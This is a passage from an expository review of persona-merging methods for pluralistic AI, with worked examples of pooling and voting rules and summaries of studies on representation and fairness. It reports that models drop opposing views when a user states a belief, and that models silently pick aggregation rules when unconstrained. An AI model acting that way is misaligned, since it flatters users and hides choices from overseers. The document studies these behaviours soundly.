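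In the study, answers covered fewer views when the prompt included the user's own belief. This could affect a merging system even if its personas are accurate. If a user asks "Why would anyone oppose car-free streets?", the model that writes the final text may favour the user's side and drop opposing views that the personas supplied.

PluralEval doesn't ask anyone whether they feel represented. During review, the area chair asked for evidence that higher scores match what people perceive as pluralism. Mundada and colleagues had by then reported a human check of the matching step, but that check tests the easier question of whether an opinion appears in the text. They also acknowledge that Reddit's users aren't representative and that the results apply to that platform. Reddit comments seldom come with reliable information about their writers' age, religion or ethnicity, so this method can't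 easily show which groups an answer left out.

### The missing test by subgroup

Wu and Bodhwani searched for work on pluralistic models up to 14 October 2026 and classified it by aim and by whose views served as the reference. Twenty-nine papers met their criteria. Four tested Overton pluralism, all using a general population as the reference. None of the four used demographic subgroups or compared countries. Wu and Bodhwani caution that such a study may exist among those they missed or excluded.

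OvertonBench could fill part of the gap, because its data include participants' demographics. A group that makes up 12% of the sample has about 145 members, who each rated answers to about three questions, giving about 435 sets of ratings. That is probably enough to estimate how well each model represents the group on average. But each question has ratings from only about seven members of the group, too few to find the different views within it. The ratings are also of ordinary models' answers, not of answers merged from several personas.

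Wu and Bodhwani propose putting the same contested question to several well-sampled groups and recording which views each group considers relevant or defensible. A stereotypical position would earn credit only if members of the group actually supported it. An experiment on persona merging could build on this as follows:

1. Members of each group write their own views and vote on one another's, as in OvertonBench. This gives a separate set of viewpoints for each group. Some questions should be ones on which the groups agree, to catch systems that invent differences.
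2. The researchers collect several answers of equal length to each question: a merged answer from demographic personas, the same model's default answer, its answer with an instruction to include diverse views, a merged answer from drafts without personas, and one written by a person who has read the groups' views.
3. Other members of each group read the answers in random order, without knowing who or what wrote them. They rate how well each represents their perspective and whether they approve of it.
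4. They also vote on each separate claim in the answers, which gives a measure of validity.

Hiding the source matters because some people distrust anything they know an AI wrote. Stray and colleagues found this distrust in 13% of participants' comments on default answers they disliked. The human-written answer would show how well a single text can represent people.

The sample needn't be very large. If we assume that the difference between a person's ratings of two answers has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, about 125 members of a group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.3 points on a question. With six groups and ten questions, and each person rating answers to three of the questions, the study would need 2,500 raters, about a third of the number in the study of political neutrality. Detecting views that only a tenth of a group holds would take a larger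 sample, since only 12 or 13 of the 125 members would hold them.

The most informative comparison is between the two merged answers, one made with personas and one without. If members of a group feel better represented by the persona version and recognise its claims as views they hold, the personas have probably added real information about the group. If both versions do equally well, the gain comes from combining several drafts, and the demographic labels are unnecessary. If the persona version scores higher on coverage but members reject many of its claims about people like them, it is repeating the model's assumptions.

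## How the merging rules differ in fairness

Even if the personas were perfectly accurate, it would still be unclear what a fair merged answer is. Suppose a system correctly predicts the views of three groups on a question with three possible answers, X, Y and Z. The table uses invented numbers to show the share of each group that supports each answer.

| Group | Share of population | X | Y | Z |
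|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| B | 30% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| C | 10% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Each group has a different favourite, so a vote with one ballot per group ends in a tie. Other rules produce a winner, but which one depends on the rule.

| Merging rule | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, population weighting | 0.485 | 0.375 | 0.140 | X |
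| Linear pool, equal weighting | 0.317 | 0.433 | 0.250 | Y |
| Logarithmic pool, population weighting | 0.456 | 0.426 | 0.118 | X |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weighting | 0.249 | 0.529 | 0.222 | Y |
| Support in the least supportive group | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Y |

The first figure for X, for example, is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.485. The equal logarithmic pool takes the geometric means of the groups' shares, which are 0.191, 0.407 and 0.171, and divides each by their sum to give the figures in the table.

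X wins when the merging rule takes group size into account, because group A is large and likes X, but a rule that ignores size picks Y, which has the support of at least a quarter of every group. The logarithmic pool favours Y more strongly than the linear pool does because X's 5% support in group C greatly lowers its score.

Counting every person equally doesn't guarantee a win for X either, because X has only 48.5% of first choices, short of a majority. If everyone who supports X or Z ranks Y second, Y beats X by 51.5% to 48.5% and Z by 86% to 14%. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, would then choose Y.

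### The rule in each system

The systems covered so far use very different rules, and some leave the decision to a model.

| System | How it merges | What gives a group more influence |
|---|---|---|
| Jury learning | Mean rating within each jury, then the median across juries | More seats, or stronger ratings |
| Modular Pluralism, written answers | A model summarises the comments | The summarising model's choices |
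| Modular Pluralism, multiple choice | Linear pool, equal weighting by default | More community models with similar views |
| Demographic Pluralism | Linear pool with a choice of weights | A larger population, or more groups |
| CHOIR | Weighted sum of token scores, similar to a logarithmic pool | Strong opposition to an option |
| Multi-Persona Thinking | A model judges the answers after discussion | Arguments that the model finds convincing |
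| Plurals | A moderator model follows the user's instruction | The user's choice of personas, structure and instruction |
| Habermas Machine | Schulze method applied to rankings | More participants who prefer a draft |
| Blair and Larson's token search | Best result for the least satisfied participant | Being the least satisfied |

### Group size or equal standing

Population weighting gives every person the same influence. Equal weighting gives members of smaller groups more influence, because each group counts the same regardless of its size. In the example, each member of C has six times as much influence as each member of A.

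Equal standing makes sense when the groups matter as groups, for instance when the question concerns the rights of a religious minority that would lose every population-weighted count. It is harder to defend on a policy question that affects everyone alike, where it lets 40% of the population outweigh the other 60%. A designer can also set the weights between population shares and equal shares. In the example, moving them slightly less than halfway towards equal shares changes the winner from X to Y.

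Equal weighting also gives a group more influence if the designer splits it, as the Belgian example showed and Wu and Bodhwani point out. If the designer splits group A into A1 and A2, which have identical views, each of the four groups now has a quarter of the influence, and X wins by 0.4125 to 0.3875.

Population weighting avoids this problem because A1 and A2 would each get 30%. The equal logarithmic pool is less sensitive than the linear one and would still give Y, with 48%. It switches to X only when the designer divides A into four.

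The list of personas is therefore part of the merging rule. A developer could change the result without openly changing any weights by adding one persona for young members of A and another for old ones. Fixing the list before anyone sees the answers would prevent deliberate manipulation, but someone would still have to choose which differences deserve a separate persona.

Wu and Bodhwani note that population weights estimate how common an opinion is only if the groups form a partition, meaning that everyone belongs to exactly one group. Personas for "women", "people over 65" and "Muslims" don't form a partition, because a Muslim woman over 65 would count three times and a young Christian man would not count at all.

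As in Demographic Pluralism, the weights have little effect on the merged answer when the personas give similar answers. If a model understates the differences between groups, a designer might therefore wrongly conclude that the choice of weights is unimportant.

### Average support or the worst-off group

Choosing Y over X lowers overall support from 48.5% to 37.5% but raises support in the least supportive group from 5% to 25%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad it is for a group to get an answer that almost none of its members want.

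The same conflict arises between two people. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) gives an example in which two users rate five options from 0 to 10. Choosing the highest total selects an option rated 1 and 9. Choosing the highest minimum, a rule called Least Misery in research on group recommendations, selects an option that both users rated 4.

A worst-off-group rule protects small groups whatever their size, and duplicating a group has no effect on it. But dividing a group whose members disagree can matter a great deal. Suppose group C consists of two halves, each 5% of the population, with these views:

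| Half of group C | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| C2 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The figures for C1 and C2 average to the original figures for C. But the lowest support for X is now 2% (in C1), the lowest for Y is 2% (in C2), and the lowest for Z is still 5% (in A). The rule therefore chooses Z, which only 14% of the population supports.

The rule also depends on the accuracy of a single number. If a model wrongly gives C2 almost no support for Y, that error can decide the answer for everyone, whereas a population-weighted average would shift by only 5% of the error. Persona outputs are often least accurate for small groups, so a worst-off rule relies most heavily on the least accurate predictions. The rule is safer with real participants, as long as they have no reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction.

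A less extreme option is to require a minimum level of support in every group, such as 20%, and choose the most popular answer that meets it. In the original example this gives Y, because X and Z both fall short. But someone has to set the minimum and decide what to do when no answer meets it.

### What linear and logarithmic pools preserve

Researchers studied these rules long before anyone applied them to language models. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews ways of combining experts' numerical opinions. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) sets out the main theorems on what each kind of pool preserves. The table leaves out the trivial case in which one member has all the weight.

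| Property | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| If all members give the same distribution, the pool gives it too | Yes | Yes |
| The pooled probability of an answer depends only on the members' probabilities for that answer | Yes | No |
| Updating on shared evidence gives the same result before or after pooling | No | Yes |
| The rule works when members give probabilities of zero | Yes | Not in general |

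Dietrich and List call the first three properties unanimity preservation, eventwise independence and external Bayesianity. If there are more than two possible answers, linear pools are the only rules that have both unanimity preservation and eventwise independence for every possible set of member distributions. Logarithmic pools have unanimity preservation and external Bayesianity if every probability is above zero. Other rules have both too, and Dietrich and List think the extra conditions that would rule those out are too technical to be compelling.

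Eventwise independence stops whoever writes the options from changing an answer's pooled support when nobody's opinion of that answer has changed. Suppose someone rewrites the question from the example as "Y or not Y?" The groups' support for Y is still 0.25, 0.60 and 0.45, and the equal linear pool still gives 0.433. But the equal logarithmic pool falls from 0.529 to 0.426, so Y changes from a majority to a minority answer.

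The linear pool's guarantee requires each member's weight to stay the same for every answer to a question. A designer can give women more influence on a question about women's rights, but can't give group C extra influence on answer Z alone, because the merged probabilities might no longer add up to 1.

External Bayesianity matters for questions of fact. If the numbers in the example are three experts' beliefs, and the experts learn something that doubles the odds of X against each alternative, the equal logarithmic pool gives X a probability of 0.398 whether the update comes before or after pooling. The linear pool gives 0.417 if the update comes first and 0.481 if it comes second. A developer who uses a linear pool would thus get different answers depending on whether they add a new fact to every persona's prompt or use it to adjust the merged distribution.

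This argument is much weaker for opinions. If 70% of a group supports something, that figure is a share of people, not a degree of certainty, and evidence needn't change it by Bayes' rule. Dietrich and List conclude that linear pools can be justified procedurally, as fair representations of their members' opinions, but not epistemically, as the best use of evidence. Logarithmic pools have the better epistemic justification when everyone relies on the same information.

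Neither kind of average is right when people have separate information. If several experts each reach a probability of 0.9 from independent private evidence, the combined evidence supports a probability above 0.9. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities in this case, with a correction for what the experts believed beforehand. Multiplying would be a mistake for personas on one model, because they share many of their errors.

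A logarithmic pool can give a single persona a near-veto over an answer that a real minority of its group supports. In the example, suppose a model puts group C's support for X at 0.001 instead of 0.05 and adds the difference to Z. With equal weighting, the linear pool's figure for X falls only from 0.317 to 0.300, while the logarithmic pool's falls from 0.249 to 0.082. Overconfident models, such as Llama 3.3 70B in the survey tests described earlier, often make this kind of error.

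A more recent result favours the logarithmic pool. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) measures a member's satisfaction with an answer by the logarithm of the probability that the member gives it. By this measure, a logarithmic pool can make every member better off than the member's own distribution would, because the pool can concentrate on answers that everyone likes. This requires at least three possible answers and can never happen with a linear pool. The paper compares linear pooling to random dictatorship, where one member, drawn in proportion to the weights, decides for everyone.

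The theorem shows only that some sets of beliefs and weights have this property. In the three-group example, the equal logarithmic pool leaves all three groups worse off under the same measure. The theorem is therefore a weak reason to prefer logarithmic pools for representing people, especially given how they treat near-zero predictions.

### When the merged reasons contradict the conclusion

A merged text contains reasons as well as a conclusion, which creates a problem that a single label doesn't have. Suppose three personas agree that a city should close its centre to cars if, and only if, the air would become much cleaner and local shops could survive.

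| Persona | Much cleaner air? | Shops survive? | Close the centre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | No |
| Second | No | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each persona's views are consistent, but combining the majority view on each claim would produce an inconsistent answer, in which a closure would clean the air and shops would survive, but the city shouldn't go ahead with it.

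List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure. A majority accepts each of three premises: the danger is serious, the measure would work, and the loss is bearable. Yet all three workers reject the sacrifice because each disagrees with a different premise.

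No adjustment to the size of the majority can solve the problem in general. List and Pettit consider groups of at least two people who judge at least two separate claims, together with their conjunction and its negation. They prove that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of individually rational judgments.
- It treats all people alike.
- It treats all claims alike, so that the same pattern of support always produces the same verdict.
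- Its collective judgments are complete, consistent and include everything that follows from them.

A system can avoid the conflict by giving up one of the conditions. Giving priority to the premises produces a coherent answer, but one that favours closing the centre, which two of the three personas oppose. Giving priority to the conclusion keeps the majority's "no", but the system must drop or reverse one of the reasons that a majority accepts.

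Another way to keep the merged judgments consistent is to give one member authority, which can happen unintentionally. If each group in the three-group example votes as a block, with votes in proportion to its population, group A wins every vote with its 60%. The merged judgments are then always as consistent as A's, but B and C have no influence.

The problem also disappears if an odd number of people can be lined up so that, for every claim, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. The majority's judgments then always match those of the person in the middle, so they are consistent. Personas that differ only in how left-wing or right-wing they are might fit this pattern, but personas that combine religion, age and income are less likely to.

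A distribution can show the same disagreement without contradiction. In the car example, two-thirds of the personas expect much cleaner air, two-thirds expect the shops to survive, and one-third believe both and support the closure. The contradiction appears only when someone turns each figure into a yes or no. A written answer can also avoid the contradiction by keeping each persona's reasons with its conclusion.

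A summary that mixes reasons from several comments without attribution, as Modular Pluralism's can, has no protection against combining reasons that contradict each other. A capable summarising model would probably detect an obvious contradiction, but it might resolve it by leaving out a reason without the reader knowing. The problem may not be limited to merged answers, since *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (2022) connects it to the inconsistent output of individual language models.

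### Consensus, dissent and a usable answer

Reporting only the winning answer hides disagreement, and some merged distributions hide it too. In the three-group example, the equal logarithmic pool makes Y look like a majority choice, although it is the favourite answer of only 37.5% of the population.

Preserving disagreement can help even with a goal most people share, such as reducing toxicity. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 27,375 ratings of model responses from 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany and used them to train several language and reasoning models. Training that preserved disagreement between raters reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than training on majority votes did. One likely reason is that a narrow split and a unanimous judgment produce the same majority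 label.

That experiment suggests that majority voting can discard information a model could use. But it merged ratings before training, so it doesn't show that a merged answer should display dissent. Ratings also differed between groups. For example, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, so the makeup of a majority could affect which responses the model learned to avoid.

A full distribution preserves dissent but may not help someone who has to act. One compromise is to return a short list of answers. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B debate multiple-choice questions and state a probability for each answer. The system averaged the probabilities with equal weights (an equal linear pool) and kept every answer above a threshold. It acted on the answer if only one remained and passed the list to a person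 if several did.

Wang and colleagues set the threshold using questions with known answers, so that the list would contain the right answer at least 95% of the time on average, provided new questions resembled the old ones. In 586 cases, the models all agreed on a wrong answer by the final round. The list contained more than one answer, or none, in 81.9% of these cases, so the system would have sent them to human review. Simpler confidence thresholds caught about as many errors, but they lacked the guarantee and didn't produce a list.

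A contested question has no right answer that could be used to set the threshold. In the three-group example, a threshold of 0.3 on the equal linear pool would keep X and Y but drop Z, the favourite of half of group C. A threshold of 0.2 would keep everything and leave the user with the original problem. The threshold then determines how much support a view needs before the system mentions it, and no longer measures the risk of error.

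### One answer or a long series

A rule that looks acceptable for one decision can be unfair when a system uses it repeatedly. Suppose a city faces ten questions on which the three groups have the same pattern of support as in the example. The table shows each group's average support for the chosen answers.

| Choice over ten questions | Group A | Group B | Group C | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
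| X every time | 70% | 20% | 5% | 48.5% |
| Y every time | 25% | 60% | 45% | 37.5% |
| X six times, Y three times, Z once | 50% | 32% | 21.5% | 41.75% |

A system that weights answers by population and picks the most popular one would choose X all ten times, so Group C would never get its preferred answer, although it makes up 10% of the population. Over a series, a system can instead share out the choices among the groups, as in the last row, which it can't do with a single answer.

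*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a fixed rule can be proportional in this way. The rules rank items, such as patients waiting for a kidney or charities waiting for donated food. Each type of voter has a set of weights for how much each feature of an item should count, and the system must merge these into one set that it uses for every ranking.

The obvious method is to average the weights by population. Suppose 60% of voters want one set of weights and 40% want exactly the opposite. The average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the majority's weights. Multiplying all weights by the same positive number doesn't change a ranking, so the result is the majority's ranking, and the minority disagrees with the order of every pair of items for as long as the rule is in use.

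Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, which treats each set of weights as a direction and finds the direction with the smallest average squared angle to them, counting each type of voter by its population share. In this example, the two types are 180° apart, and the angular mean lies 72° from the majority and 108° from the minority. If every direction of difference between items is equally likely, two sets of weights agree on a share of pairs equal to 1 minus their angle divided by 180°. The majority therefore agrees with 60% of the angular mean's pairwise rankings and the minority with 40%.

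This provably works for any number of voter types. On average over time, each type agrees with at least its population share of the pairwise rankings, provided the items are spread evenly in all directions (a spherically symmetric distribution). But no fixed rule that adds up weighted features can guarantee that share within every batch of items, though the shortfall shrinks as batches get larger.

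Baharav and colleagues tested the rules on three datasets of real people's preferences. At first the choice of rule hardly mattered, because the participants mostly agreed. The researchers then kept only the two features on which people disagreed most. The table shows the agreement of the worst-treated voter as a multiple of that voter's proportional share, so a figure below 1 means the rule failed to give that voter a proportional share.

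| Dataset, reduced to two features | Ordinary average | Angular mean | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food donations | 1.9 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Kidney allocation | 0.3 | 3.3 | 76 |
| Driverless-car dilemmas | 0.4 | 1.9 | 30 |

The adaptive rule, Proportional Sequential Borda, builds each ranking one item at a time and reduces the weight of voters who have just got what they wanted. It can compensate voters within a batch, which fixed weights can't do.

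But a proportional share is a low standard for small groups. The kidney dataset has 404 people with equal weight, so each person's share is agreement with only about 0.25% of the rankings. A score of 3.3 means the worst-treated person agreed with about 0.8%. A random ranking would agree with everyone about half the time, though it would also ignore everything people agree on. For a minority of 10%, the guarantee rules out total exclusion but still permits a very bad result.

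Persona systems could use the same idea when one community is subject to many decisions, such as moderation verdicts on a forum. It suits chatbots less well because few users ask a long series of comparable questions, and someone who gets an unhelpful answer gains nothing if the system later favours their group in a stranger's conversation.

### Who may choose the rule

Since X and Y can each win under a defensible rule, whoever chooses the rule has considerable power over the answer. In jury learning, the operator chooses it by allocating the jury seats, and in Demographic Pluralism, the developer does. When a system only prompts a model to combine several views, the model determines the rule, which is usually not disclosed.

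Du tested how models handle the choice of merging rule, using 1,000 artificial sets of ratings and 1,000 based on real film ratings. Each set had two users and five options. In 600 of each 1,000 sets, the option with the highest total rating differed from the one that was best for the less satisfied user. Each model received every set under three conditions: with no mention of who should choose the rule, with an instruction to leave that choice to the users, and with permission to choose the rule itself.

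The table shows how often the models recommended a single option when the two rules disagreed, and how often they recommended the option with the highest total when they were allowed to choose.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended one option, no instruction | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Recommended one option, users choose the rule | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
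| Recommended one option, model may choose | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Matched the highest total, artificial ratings | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Matched the highest total, film ratings | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

Without an instruction, the models nearly always made the choice themselves. When told to consult the user if reasonable approaches led to different choices, they almost always explained which option each approach would favour and asked which approach to use. This mostly shows that they can follow the instruction. Under the same instruction, they still recommended the users' shared favourite in 83% to 100% of cases where there was one.

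The models differed even though they could all apply the rules. When Du told them which rule to use, they chose the right option in all 1,500 trials. But when no rule was specified, repeating a request changed the chosen option in 8.0% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10.0% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 20.4% for Claude Sonnet 5. Describing the same ratings as a choice of restaurant or a travel plan also changed the result in 14% to 24% of cases, although for Claude this was little more than the variation from repeating the request.

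These cases were simple, with two people and explicit numbers. A model summarising six long comments has far more freedom, and nobody can check its choice against a formula.

The instability is a strong argument for a fixed public rule. People know in advance how the system will treat them, auditors can recompute the result, and a group that thinks the rule is unfair can object to something specific. A fixed rule also prevents a developer from trying several rules and publishing the one whose answer they prefer. Baharav and colleagues accept some loss of proportionality for a similar reason, since a fixed set of weights makes clear what counts in every case.

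No single merging rule is right for every question. Du cites research on group recommendations in which the best strategy depends on how preferences are distributed within the group. Wu and Bodhwani observe that protecting minorities, estimating how common an opinion is and improving the result for the worst-off group may each justify different weights. Dietrich and List reach a similar conclusion about pooling beliefs. It would be odd to give a minority's mistaken belief about a historical date equal standing, or to let a majority's size settle whether a minority finds a word insulting.

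A sensible compromise is to publish in advance when each rule applies. For instance, a system might use population weighting when it estimates public opinion, and require a minimum level of support in every group when it recommends a policy. The model could still misclassify a question, but an outsider could at least identify the mistake.

Letting the user choose the rule is less attractive for persona systems than it was in Du's experiment, where the rule combined the ratings of the users in the conversation. Someone who asks a persona system a question usually doesn't represent the groups it simulates, and may prefer the rule that makes their own side win. Members of those groups have a better claim to choose, but that would require asking real people. If the developer chooses instead, the system can recalculate the answer under other rules with little extra computation, because it already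 has the persona outputs. In the three-group example, it could then show the user that X has the most support overall and that Y has more support across the groups.
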